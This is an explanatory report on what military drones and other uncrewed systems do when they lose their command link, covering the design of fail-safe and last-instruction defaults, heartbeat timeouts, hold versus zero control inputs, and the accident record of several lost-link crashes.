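# What military autonomous systems do when they lose contact, and the risks of following the last instruction

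## Why a machine needs a rule for lost contact

Armed forces operate many uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, counted well over 20,000 in the US inventory alone. Operators supervise them over radio or satellite links that carry commands out and status reports back. Lost link means that a machine and its operator can no longer exchange commands or reports. The machine is usually still moving when this happens, and it may be carrying a weapon, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do. Their choice is its lost-link default. Under one kind, the last-instruction default, the machine keeps carrying out the most recent valid instruction it received, which can be anything from a throttle setting to an order to attack.

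An operator sends an armed drone to strike a military vehicle parked at a crossroads. Ten minutes into the flight, the link drops. The operator can no longer steer the drone, see through its camera or call it back. The drone still has fuel, a working autopilot, a live warhead and a set of coordinates. Its designers had to choose beforehand what it would do next, and they had roughly six options.

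| Default | What the drone does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to its launch point or to another point that the operator chose beforehand | It brings a live weapon back over friendly troops, and its track can show an opponent where the operators are |
| Circle | Holds its position and waits for contact to resume | Fuel runs down, and if a nearby jammer caused the loss, contact may never resume |
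| Land | Comes down at the nearest suitable place | Whoever reaches it first gets the airframe, the software and the warhead |
| Destroy itself | Detonates or wrecks its own components | Blast and debris fall on whatever is below |
| Continue the route | Flies the remaining waypoints without attacking | It may cross airspace that has since filled with other aircraft |
| Complete the attack | Flies to the target and strikes | The vehicle may have left, or the operator may have wanted to cancel |

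Designers can also chain these responses, so that a drone circles for some minutes, then heads home, then lands wherever it is when the battery runs low. Setting no rule is also a choice. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a handbook for engineers and programme managers, describes a drone with no return points in its navigation software. If it lost its command link, it would fly on until it was out of range.

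### Safe for whom

A fail-safe design responds to a failure by entering the state its designers judge least harmful. A fail-operational design continues its task despite the failure. A fail-deadly design attacks when it loses control or contact, usually because its owner hopes to deter an attack by making retaliation certain.

Fail-safe design is easiest where a machine has a harmless resting state. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety-critical systems*, a post on an engineering forum, gives the example of a burner controller that turns the flame off when it detects a fault. An airliner a few seconds from touchdown has no such resting state, so aviation uses fail-operational design for automatic landing. Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition* describes a system that can still complete the approach, flare and landing automatically after a failure below a set height. The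 forum post also describes a fail-passive autopilot, which leaves the aircraft controllable after a fault so that the pilot can take over. The table above omits that option because a drone that has lost contact with its pilot has nobody to take over.

Whether a state counts as least harmful depends on whose harm the designers count. For a crewed spacecraft, the order of priority is fairly clear. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2024) recommends designs that let the crew recover the system after a failure and, where full recovery is impossible, bring the crew back safely. An unmanned weapon has no crew, whose survival would normally take priority, so its designers have to weigh the mission and harm to the operator's own troops, civilians near the target or under the flight path, and the people on the other side. The *fail safe* glossary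 entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term as a way of ending system functions that prevents damage to "specified" data, property and life, so someone has to decide which of these to protect.

Military definitions of a safe state conflict. The main text of the US Department of Defense's 2021 guide defines it as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment. By that test, armed weapons are unsafe in storage or transit but safe while the machine engages a target, "except to the enemy". The guide's glossary instead defines a safe state as one in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. The drone flying on to the crossroads with a live warhead can count as safe under the first definition but not under the second, and it is doubtful whether an airborne, fuelled, armed aircraft could meet the second in any state.

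A preset safe state can also be a poor one. The guide describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat went into its preset safe state, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. The US Department of Defense suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative design. This is sensible for a broken cable, but it would not work if the boat had also lost its communications link.

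Whether a nuclear force counts as fail-safe depends on which harm it is meant to avoid. The forum post classes nuclear weapons that launch only on command as fail-safe, since nobody can order a launch once communications are down. That is right if the harm is an unauthorised launch. But a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate could regard being unable to launch as the worst possible failure, and fail-deadly designs start from that view.

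### Refusing permission, and why a moving weapon cannot simply refuse

Computer security has a much cleaner rule. A system should refuse every request for access unless some rule allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle "fail-safe defaults" in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight principles for controlling access to stored information. They credited it to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965.

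Their first reason was that the designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and an overlooked object is safer if access to it is denied by default. Their second was that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone who should have access, which people notice quickly. An error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let in someone who should be kept out, and this may go unnoticed in normal use.

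The rule works for a file because a file stays where it is. A refusal delays the user, and an administrator can reverse it. It is not obvious what the drone's software should refuse. If it refuses to fire, the aircraft is still in the air and has to go somewhere. If it refuses to follow the planned route, it needs permission for another one, and if it refuses to fly, the aircraft falls. Every action in the table, including landing, is one that somebody would have to permit.

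A machine's permission state is the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. As a partial solution, designers can make this set shrink when the link drops. A drone that carries bombs under its wings can lose permission to release them but keep permission to fly home. This is probably the closest military equivalent of denial by default. It fits less well where the aircraft is itself the warhead, because the weapon travels wherever the aircraft does. It hardly fits at all in the last seconds of a dive, when software that stops steering only changes where the explosion happens. A policy objection is that the US Department of Defense directive governing such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), expressly says that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets.

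Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles, that a system should check authority at every access, applies even more directly to last-instruction defaults. They were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change and the remembered result then needs updating. A last-instruction default relies on a remembered check. The operator had the authority to order the strike when the command arrived, but with the link lost, the machine can't receive any change to that authority. Saltzer and Schroeder also saw the difficulty of withdrawing access from someone who is already using a file. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may be severely disruptive. An attack already under way presents the same choice with much higher stakes.

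### Five levels of instruction

"The last instruction" can mean at least five different things, and a machine will behave quite differently depending on which one it holds.

The lowest level is a control setting, such as a throttle position, a rudder angle or a degree of bank. If the machine holds that setting, its motors and control surfaces stay where the last command put them, so a drone in a left turn keeps turning left. The software needs no information about the surroundings to do this, but the setting is likely to be wrong within seconds.

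A route is a series of waypoints. The autopilot holds a route by flying from one waypoint to the next and correcting for wind. To do this, the drone has to determine its position, which is harder if whatever broke the command link has also blocked satellite navigation.

A task sets out a kind of work and its limits, such as patrolling an area for two hours and attacking any radar that starts transmitting. Loitering weapons, which circle over an area while searching for targets, operate at this level. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) described them as the only offensive weapons then known to find and attack targets autonomously. Humans fix the loitering time, the area and the category of target in advance, so if a weapon continues its task after losing contact, its software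 chooses the individual target.

Even when the operator has already chosen a target, in this case the vehicle at the crossroads, the drone can follow that instruction in two ways. If it stores coordinates, it will strike the crossroads whether or not the vehicle is there. If it stores an image of the vehicle and tracks it, as drones with target lock do in Ukraine, it can follow the vehicle down the road, possibly into a village.

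The highest level is the commander's reason for giving the order. Suppose the vehicle directs artillery and the commander wants the shelling of a bridge to stop. A machine following that purpose might leave the vehicle alone because the shelling has already stopped, or attack a second vehicle that has taken over its work. Armies expect officers who are out of contact to act this way. Software would have to infer what the commander wanted in circumstances that nobody had described to it, and the operator could not correct a bad inference.

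Higher-level instructions generally stay useful for longer, but they leave more for the machine to interpret. Instructions at different levels can also conflict. A US Department of Defense guide gives the example of a drone with standing orders to return to base if it loses its link. Just before the link failed, its weapons had been powered up and it had received a command to fire. According to the guide, if contact resumes, the drone and weapons should default to "the planned or expected state". The example does not specify what happens to the fire command while contact is lost.

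US policy also distinguishes two legal categories of weapon by whether the operator assigns a task or a target. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A drone that attacks any radar in an area is therefore autonomous. The drone sent to the crossroads is semi-autonomous, even if it completes the attack after losing contact, because the definition depends on who selected the target, not on whether anyone can still stop the strike.

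Under other definitions, the drone becomes more autonomous the moment its link drops. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that autonomy is generally understood as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, using its sensors and programming. Hall similarly wrote that a system's degree of autonomy may vary as it goes in and out of contact with operators.

### Why links fail

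Distance and terrain cause many losses of contact without enemy interference. At the frequencies most drones use, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth limits their range. Over flat ground, the maximum range in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a 10-metre mast and a drone at 100 metres, that gives about 54 kilometres. If the drone descends to 20 metres to attack, the range drops to about 31 kilometres. A drone attacking a target 40 kilometres away will therefore lose a direct link during its final descent, when the operator has most reason to want one. Hills and buildings shorten the range further.

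Jamming overwhelms the signal with interference. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so the transmitter closer to the receiver has an advantage. In open air and at equal power, a jammer 2 kilometres from the drone delivers a signal a hundred times stronger than an operator 20 kilometres away. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce this advantage, but a jammer that is strong or close enough can still block the signal.

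A satellite relay lets a drone operate beyond the horizon from its ground station, but it adds new points of failure, including the satellite, the ground station and the dish on the aircraft. A steep bank can also break the connection by putting a wing between the dish and the satellite. The connection normally returns when the aircraft levels out, but if the drone is programmed to hold its last control setting when it loses contact, it may stay in the bank that caused the loss.

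A commander may order a machine to approach its target without sending or receiving anything, because transmissions give away its position. If the machine returned home because of this planned silence, the plan would fail. The US Department of Defense therefore wants unmanned systems to distinguish a planned loss of communications from an unexpected one, and to revert to a safe state only when an unexpected loss has lasted for a preset time, called the timeout.

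The best response to lost contact depends on the cause. If a hill blocks the signal, a drone might do well to carry on for half a minute. A satellite outage could last for hours, and jamming suggests that an opponent is close by. But the onboard receiver detects much the same thing in each case, an absence of valid messages. Unless someone planned the silence in advance, the software has to infer the cause from other sensor data.

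## Detecting the loss and holding the last control setting

A radio receiver can detect a failed link only by the absence of incoming messages, but a working link often goes quiet too. Designers therefore have each side send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, whether or not it has anything else to send. The receiving side restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches the timeout, the software treats the link as lost and starts the response its designers chose.

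Armed forces rarely publish these settings. Civilian drones are much better documented, particularly those that run the open-source autopilots PX4 or ArduPilot. Both autopilots can exchange heartbeats in MAVLink, a common message format for drones and ground stations. MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* leaves the timing to the designer, but notes that on radio links each side typically sends one heartbeat a second and treats the other as disconnected after missing four or five. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* gives a default wait of 5 seconds for multirotor drones. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, part of the manual for a drone sold to governments, gives a much longer default of 60 seconds, after which the aircraft returns.

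Spacecraft engineers use the same mechanism, which they call a command-loss timer. Every command from Earth restarts it. If it runs out, the onboard software treats the spacecraft's own receiver as no longer reliable, and may switch to backup radio hardware, put the spacecraft into a safe state, or do both. Presuming an onboard fault makes sense because nobody can go out to repair the receiver. A spacecraft coasting between planets also usually has time to try one radio after another, whereas a low-flying drone may have only seconds.

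### Responding in stages

Autopilots often respond in stages so that a brief outage does not end the flight. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes two stages for fixed-wing aircraft. After a short timeout, the plane normally circles, partly because turning may help its antenna pick up the signal again. If contact resumes, it goes back to what it was doing. If contact is still lost after a second, longer timeout, the plane normally heads for its launch point. It then keeps going even if contact resumes, until the operator selects another mode.

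PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a similar sequence for a drone flown manually. Until the timeout, the drone keeps flying on the "last known stick position", so the guide warns operators to keep the timeout short. The drone then hovers or circles for a set delay in case the pilot's controller reconnects. PX4 calls this Hold mode, although the drone now holds its position rather than its control settings. After the delay, it returns, lands or does whatever else the operator chose. A single outage can therefore take the drone through three defaults, the first of which follows the last instruction at the lowest level, the control setting.

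Operators can also turn off the response to a lost link. PX4 lets them choose flight modes in which the autopilot ignores the loss, and ArduPilot has a setting that leaves an automatic mission running. In an older version of PX4, losing contact with the pilot's hand controller had no effect during automatic missions, according to PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*. In each of these cases, the drone keeps flying the route it already has.

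### How long to wait

A short timeout causes false alarms, and a long one lets the aircraft fly further before it reacts. Suppose a link has 20 short outages an hour, with exponentially distributed lengths averaging 2 seconds. The chance that an outage lasts longer than T seconds is e^(−T/2), so a timeout of T seconds gives 20 × e^(−T/2) false alarms an hour.

| Timeout | False alarms an hour | Distance flown at 50 m/s before reacting |
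|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 7.4 | 100 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.6 | 250 m |
| 10 seconds | 0.13 | 500 m |
| 15 seconds | 0.01 | 750 m |

On these assumptions, waiting another 4.6 seconds cuts false alarms by a factor of ten, while the aircraft flies another 230 metres. That trade looks good only if long outages are very rare. If a hill causes just one of the 20 outages each hour, and that outage lasts 30 seconds on average, a 5-second timeout gives about 2.4 false alarms an hour and a 10-second one about 0.84. Doubling the timeout now removes about two thirds of the false alarms instead of more than nine tenths. Getting back down to 0.13 an hour would take a timeout of about a minute, in which an aircraft at 50 m/s would cover 3 kilometres.

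A weak link can also lose single heartbeats at random without going out completely. If the aircraft misses one heartbeat in ten, at one heartbeat a second, it will miss five in a row about once in 31 hours. If it misses three in ten, it will miss five in a row about six times an hour, so by this test the link will repeatedly look lost while still delivering 70% of its messages.

Staged responses make it easier to choose a timeout. With the figures in the table, an aircraft that circles after 5 seconds and turns for home after 10 would interrupt its task 1.6 times an hour but abandon it only about once in seven hours. It would still fly only 250 metres before circling. The designer could also set a different timeout for each kind of permission, so that the aircraft quickly loses permission to release a weapon but continues along its route for longer.

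### What the timer cannot detect

A heartbeat shows little more than that a program is transmitting. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes this problem in a software library that developers use to write ground-control applications. The library keeps sending heartbeats even if the application around it has frozen, so the drone receives the same signal from a working ground station and a stuck one. Developers can switch on a "deadman timer", which stops the heartbeats unless the application repeatedly confirms that it is running. Late confirmations can cause false alarms, because they leave gaps between heartbeats that the drone may treat as a lost link.

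The confirmation still comes from software, not a person. If a shell kills the operator but leaves the transmitter working, the drone will keep receiving heartbeats and its timer will never run out. Designers could require the operator to press a key every minute or so, and many railways have a similar requirement for train drivers. This would annoy operators in routine flying and distract them in combat.

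A link can also fail in only one direction. The operator may still be watching live video from an aircraft that no longer receives commands, and will be surprised when it turns for home. In the opposite case, the aircraft receives every heartbeat but its reports do not reach the operator. ArduPilot can detect this fault if the telemetry radio reports that the ground station is receiving nothing, but the operator has to select that option.

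Some receivers can prevent the autopilot from detecting a lost signal. Operators can program them to output preset control values when the signal disappears, and can set ArduPilot to process those values as if a pilot had sent them. ArduPilot's documentation warns that this can be dangerous. In its example, an aircraft with a failing battery is already landing itself when it drops out of radio range. The receiver's preset command cancels the landing, and the aircraft crashes.

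Even when the timer works as intended, it cannot identify the cause of the silence. ArduPilot lists causes as ordinary as a loose wire or an operator switching off the ground station. In war, the cause also affects whether the operator may be trying to send a new order. If a jammer is blocking the link, the operator is probably alive and may be trying to cancel the attack. During a planned silence, the operator expects the drone to carry on. If the operator is dead, no new order will come until somebody else takes over. Gradual fading before the silence suggests distance or terrain, and strong noise suggests jamming. But a signal that stops abruptly, with no interference, fits a planned silence and a destroyed ground station equally well. An opponent who knows the drone's default response can also cause the silence on purpose.

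### When a group splits

Suppose a commander orders eight drones to attack a convoy and then cancels the order. If each drone independently has a 95% chance of receiving the cancellation, the chance that all eight receive it is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. About one time in three, at least one drone will still have the order to attack. Sending the cancellation three times would cut that risk to about 0.1%, but only if the losses are independent. A hill or jammer that blocks the signal to three of the drones will probably block every repeat as well. Those three will then continue the attack while the other five turn away, because each drone is following the last instruction it received.

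If orders are numbered, drones that can still reach one another can compare numbers and adopt the newest, but drones on opposite sides of the break cannot. Majority voting doesn't solve this, because the larger part of the group may have the old order. Acknowledgements let the commander know which drones have received the cancellation, but a drone cannot be sure that its acknowledgement arrived. Computer scientists call a version of this the two generals problem, and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that both sides will be certain of acting together.

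Drones that lose contact at different times will also time out at different times, so some may be flying home through airspace where others are still circling. Assigning each drone its own altitude in advance reduces the risk of collision.

Research on robot formations deals with an easier version of the problem. *Formation Control in Multi-Agent Systems Over Packet Dropping Links* (2015) considers how robots that exchange measurements to coordinate their positions can handle dropped messages. In its simulations, combining the present measurement with an estimate from the previous moment worked better than repeating the old value or substituting zero. Blending suits positions because a point between two positions is still a position, but there is no useful midpoint between an order to attack and an order to return.

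### Repeating the last input or setting it to zero

Until the timeout, a machine under direct control still needs a setting for its motors and control surfaces. Control engineers have studied how to choose one for machines that receive commands in packets from a remote controller. When a packet fails to arrive, a machine following the hold-input rule repeats the last command, while one following the zero-input rule sets the command to zero.

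Holding the last command is a plausible choice during a manoeuvre, because the correct command is usually close to the previous one, but once the machine has settled it needs little or no correction, which favours zero input. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, set out both arguments and compared the rules mathematically. He knew of no earlier direct comparison apart from one simple example, and thought that researchers had used zero input mainly because it made the equations easier.

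His simplest model describes the machine by a single number, x, its deviation from where it should be. At each step k,

x₍ₖ₊₁₎ = a·xₖ + uₖ

where uₖ is the input that actually reaches the machine. In his main example a is 1.2, so the deviation grows by 20% a step if nothing corrects it. The controller knows x exactly and sends the command L·x, where L is a fixed number called the gain. Each packet has the same probability ν of being lost, independently of the others. The cost of a rule is the expected sum, over all future steps, of w·x² + r·u², where w is the penalty for deviation and r the penalty for using the controls. Schenato found the best gain for each rule before comparing them.

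Both rules keep this system stable only if ν is below 1/a², which is about 69% when a is 1.2. For example, with zero input and a gain of −a, a packet that arrives cancels the deviation completely, while a lost one multiplies the squared deviation by a². On average, each step therefore multiplies the squared deviation by νa², so it shrinks only if νa² is less than 1.

When using the controls costs nothing (r = 0) and the starting deviation is 1, the total costs are

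- zero input: w / (1 − νa²)
- hold input: w(1 − ν²a²) / (1 − νa²)²

The second is larger at every loss rate between zero and the stability limit, so zero input always performs better. Holding does worse because it can overshoot. For example, if the deviation starts at 1, a command of −1.2 brings it exactly to 0. If the next two packets are lost, zero input leaves it there, but hold input repeats −1.2 twice and drives the deviation to −1.2 and then −2.64. Limiting this overshoot requires a much weaker gain. At 50% loss, Schenato's best gain is −0.375 for holding and −1.2 for zero input, so the machine that holds its input also recovers more slowly once packets get through.

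The result can reverse when using the controls carries a high penalty. The table shows what Schenato's general equations give for the same machine, with w = 1 and a starting deviation of 1.

| Packets lost | Free control (r = 0): zero | Free control (r = 0): hold | Costly control (r = 10): zero | Costly control (r = 10): hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.17 | 1.35 | 7.81 | 7.42 |
| 50% | 3.57 | 8.16 | 20.99 | 18.26 |
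| 65% | 15.6 | 95.6 | 86.2 | 148.4 |

When control inputs are heavily penalised, holding lowers the total penalty by about 5% at a loss rate of 10% and by 13% at 50%, but raises it greatly at 65%. The calculation confirms Schenato's finding that neither rule is always better. A high penalty on inputs favours small commands that change slowly, and repeating such a command for a step or two does little harm, but long runs of lost packets bring the overshoot back. The paper's short formula for this case appears to omit the penalty on repeated inputs, which makes holding look better than it is. The general equations include that penalty and still support the finding.

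Li, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses*, took a more favourable view of holding. They studied links with delays and with losses that depend on whether the previous packet got through, and described hold input as much better in most cases, especially while a system is still settling. But their abstract gives this as a reason for studying the rule, and the results it lists concern when the control problem has a solution and when the system is stable. The claim fits Schenato's argument about manoeuvres but does not refute his counterexamples.

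None of this work supports holding an input indefinitely. Schenato assumed that packets fail independently and that the link keeps coming back, and he left bursts of losses to later research. Once a link is lost, every packet fails. That loss rate is well above the 69% limit, so neither rule can stabilise the machine in his example. The comparison is useful for the gaps before a timeout. After that, the machine needs its own onboard controller.

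A third approach is to send several commands at once. *A packet-based dual-rate PID control strategy* (2017) describes this method for the motors of an industrial-type robot. Each packet carries the current command and a fixed number of future ones for use if later packets don't arrive. A drone could use the same method to store the next few seconds of a manoeuvre, including the command to level out at the end. It would still need another rule for when the stored commands ran out.

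### What a held setting does to an aircraft

The effect of holding the last setting depends on what it controls. In some flight modes, the pilot's stick sets the angle of bank, so holding its last position keeps the drone in a steady turn. In others, the stick sets the rate of roll, and a drone that keeps rolling at 20 degrees a second from level will be upside down in nine seconds.

"Zero" is just as ambiguous. In PX4's *Parameter Reference*, the default failsafe value for the simulator's servo outputs depends on each output's function. Servos go to the middle of their range, a parachute output goes to its maximum, and most other outputs take the value they have when the drone is disarmed. Centred control surfaces may leave a stable aeroplane gliding roughly straight ahead, but a multirotor falls if its motors are off.

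If an aircraft flying at 50 m/s in a steady turn of 3 degrees a second loses its link and holds the turn, it completes a circle every two minutes. The circle is about 1.9 kilometres across, so the aircraft never gets further than that from where it lost contact. If the controls instead go to zero input and this levels the wings, the aircraft flies straight and is 6 kilometres away after two minutes. Near a border or a town, holding the turn could well be safer, but only because the aircraft happened to be turning when the link dropped.

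The two rules hardly differ in the first few seconds. After 5 seconds, the aircraft that held its turn is about 33 metres from where it would have been if it had flown straight, and after 10 seconds it is about 130 metres away.

Holding the last setting is riskier when an aircraft is descending. At 5 m/s, it loses 25 metres during a 5-second timeout and 300 metres in a minute. If it was 100 metres up when the link dropped, it hits the ground after 20 seconds. According to ArduPilot, some very old radio receivers hold the last roll, pitch and yaw commands when they lose the signal but cut the throttle to its minimum. An aircraft that was turning will then keep turning without power and lose height until the autopilot recognises the low throttle as a sign of lost contact.

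## Returning, circling or flying on: the accident record

A large military drone that stays out of contact for more than a short time normally stops holding its last control setting and flies a route its crew had stored on board. This lost-link flight plan is itself an instruction, and it may be hours old. In a paper on contingency procedures for uncrewed aircraft, Fern et al. describe the usual plan as a return to base, where a ground station can regain contact over a direct radio link. The details vary with the aircraft and the mission. When the paper was written, US national airspace had no standard procedure, and operators agreed their own with the Federal Aviation Administration. Fern et al. also warn that aircraft do not always fly these plans as their crews expect.

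### Loading, updating and triggering the plan

The clearest public description of such a plan is in the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2018), a report on the crash of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. A recovery crew near the airfield lands the aircraft over a direct radio link, and a mission crew flies the main part of the flight by satellite. Each crew has its own lost-link plan, which the Air Force calls an emergency mission. The plan is a numbered list of waypoints with settings such as the altitude and whether the aircraft's radio should transmit.

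The ground station stores the plan. The pilot picks the waypoint where the aircraft should start, then sends the plan from a drop-down menu. The aircraft keeps the last plan it received, so if the pilot later changes an altitude in the ground station's copy, the aircraft's copy doesn't change until the pilot sends the plan again.

The aircraft starts its stored emergency mission only if it loses the uplink, which carries the crew's commands. If it loses only the downlink, which carries video and status reports back, it still responds to the controls, but the crew cannot see what it is doing. The emergency procedure is then for the crew to switch off the uplink, which forces the aircraft to start the emergency mission. This is reasonable if the mission is well planned, since the crew would otherwise have to fly without video or status reports.

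The plan often works. The Washington Post's *When drones fall from the sky*, a year-long investigation of US military drone crashes, describes a ground station that lost power on 21 July 2008 while controlling three Predators, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, over Afghanistan. When the power came back several minutes later, two of the aircraft were circling as programmed and their pilots regained control, but the third had disappeared.

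### A plan from the wrong crew

The Reaper in the Air Force report crashed on 6 May 2017 in the US military's Central Command region, which includes the Middle East. The mission crew handed it over for landing at 20:03 GMT. Less than two minutes later, the recovery pilot sent it his own crew's emergency mission while the instructor beside him watched. The message "Emergency Mission Transmitting" appeared briefly on his display, but it meant only that the ground station was sending. The manufacturer later found from the data logs that the aircraft had never received the emergency mission.

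The pilot then powered down the aircraft's satellite modem. The checklist did not require this until after landing, but crews at the base commonly did it early so the mission crew could move on to other work. After that, the mission crew could not take back control of the aircraft unless the recovery crew first turned the modem back on through their own uplink.

At 20:25, while the aircraft was on its final approach, interference from another Reaper transmitting at high power on the ground blocked the downlink. Within about a minute, the crew switched off the uplink, as the procedure required, expecting the aircraft to fly their own plan. Instead, it climbed past 12,500 feet and flew away from the airfield with its landing gear down, because it still had the mission crew's plan on board.

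That older plan was a string of waypoints from the mission area back to the airfield. As the aircraft flew home, the mission crew kept moving the starting point forward along the list but did not delete the waypoints behind it. Five minutes before the downlink failed, the recovery pilot changed the starting point of his own plan from waypoint two to waypoint one but did not resend the plan. If the aircraft received only the new number, it would have selected waypoint one on the mission crew's list, far back in the mission area, and the aircraft did head there.

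The old plan also made recovery harder. Its first several waypoints kept the aircraft's direct-link transmitters off, and only the last few, near the airfield, would have turned them on. The crew changed antenna settings, pointed the antenna by hand and had colleagues try from a second ground station, but none of this could have restored the picture while the aircraft was not transmitting. They also tried and failed to send commands without a picture. A mission crew prepared to regain control by satellite, then learned that the modem was off.

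The aircraft did not have enough fuel to go back through all the old waypoints and return. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed, still flying the plan. Nobody was hurt, and the Air Force put the loss at $10.3 million.

The manufacturer found no malfunction in the aircraft. The Air Force concluded that the interference and the failure to upload the new plan caused the accident, and that the early modem shutdown and the undeleted waypoints contributed to it. The pilot had two later chances to send the plan, during the descent and after editing an altitude, but there is no evidence that he used either. Requiring the aircraft to acknowledge the plan would have exposed the problem on the first attempt, about 20 minutes before it mattered.

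### Home, route, fuel and navigation

In that crash, the default ran as programmed but used data from an earlier part of the flight. Other movement defaults can go wrong in the same way, although they depend on different data.

A drone can return only if its stored home position is still correct, which is easy to guarantee for a runway but not for a ship. A ship steaming at 15 knots moves about 56 kilometres in two hours. A drone that flew back to its launch coordinates at a height of 100 metres would then be just outside direct radio range of a 10-metre mast on the ship, so it might circle over empty sea without regaining contact. Crews can avoid this by sending new coordinates throughout the flight, but the drone stops receiving them once the link is lost.

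The route also has to be clear of other aircraft, since most remotely controlled aircraft had no radar or anti-collision system when The Washington Post investigated them. In August 2011, a 375-pound Army Shadow drone hit a C-130 transport descending towards a base in eastern Afghanistan and tore open its wing, but the transport landed safely. The Shadow's operator had lost track of his aircraft, although the newspaper did not attribute the collision to a lost link. When a drone has lost its link, its operator cannot move it out of the way even after a warning, so air traffic controllers have to redirect other aircraft.

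Fuel is a harder problem because a plan can become impossible to complete even if nobody changes it. Suppose a drone that flies at 200 km/h is 600 kilometres from base with four and a half hours of fuel. In still air, it needs three hours to get home, so it can circle for an hour and a half first. Against a 50 km/h headwind, it needs four hours and can circle for only 30 minutes. A plan that includes an hour of circling would get it home in still air but leave it about 75 kilometres short against the headwind. Circling is safe only if the software compares the fuel left with the distance home, or if the crew has allowed a generous margin.

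A Predator ran out of fuel at a forward base in Southwest Asia on 14 January 2005, after its crew lost contact with it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Loss of control caused Predator crash* (2005), the crew's computer control system malfunctioned, and they rebooted both control stations but never regained contact. Staying in the air until the fuel runs out gives operators as long as possible to reconnect, but nobody chooses where the aircraft comes down.

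All of these plans assume that the aircraft can navigate. In November 2013, a Reaper with a crew from Hancock Field in New York lost both its satellite positioning and its inertial navigation, which tracks movement with onboard sensors. The autopilot also received invalid data about how the aircraft was tilted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash* reports that the link then failed while the crew was turning the aircraft around. By then the aircraft was already uncontrollable, and the autopilot could not keep its wings level to follow a stored route home.

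### Plans that did not start

Old or wrong data explains the 2017 Reaper crash, but in several of the best-known runaway drone cases, the plan failed to start or the cause is still unclear.

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. It was programmed to return to base, but according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, it veered north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Accounts of how far it went range from 32 to 37 kilometres. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* put it about 40 miles from the city.

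The Fire Scout's operators recovered it by switching to another ground control station. This took about 30 minutes, according to a New York Times report summarised in IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course*. The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedure, and restricted further flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) attributed the incident to a software error combined with a user action, but on either account the aircraft did not carry out the sensible default its crew had set.

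The Army lost a Shadow drone on 31 January 2017 during training at Fort Huachuca, in southern Arizona. After an unsuccessful search, the Army concluded that the drone had probably crashed and broken up nearby. Nine days later, a hiker found it, missing a wing, in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, about 600 miles away, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*. The drone could stay up for eight or nine hours. Fortune (2017) gave its normal range as 77 miles and said it must have flown above 12,000 feet to clear the mountains. The Army did not say what had happened, but the military newspaper Stars and Stripes speculated that the drone's emergency system had failed.

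Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, compared the Shadow with a soldier who gets lost during a navigation exercise at Fort Huachuca. "He's not going to keep going and wander into Colorado," he told The Register (*US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree*, 2017). The comparison is fair in that no one was on board to notice the mountains, but a Shadow with a working return plan would not have flown to Colorado either. If the newspaper's guess is right, the flight is evidence of a fault in this drone's default response to losing contact more than of a general weakness in drones.

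Two Predators crashed in 2016 after only half of the link failed. In one crash, on 2 February, the crew lost usable downlink, and their main display became too unreliable to fly by. The uplink still worked, so the emergency mission never started and the aircraft kept responding to the crew's inputs, which put it into an unrecoverable spin. The U.S. Air Force found that the crew had failed to carry out the checklist for a lost downlink. The crew of the Reaper in 2017 did follow the procedure and switched off the uplink, which made the aircraft fly an old plan.

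In the other Predator crash, the crew lost contact during a display fault and switched control to a second console. Contact returned, but the downlink failed again about five seconds later. The crew believed that both the uplink and the downlink were down and that the aircraft was flying its emergency mission. The U.S. Air Force found that the uplink had come back and that the second console was commanding idle throttle, so the aircraft descended until it hit the ground. If the uplink had also been down, the aircraft would at least have started its emergency mission.

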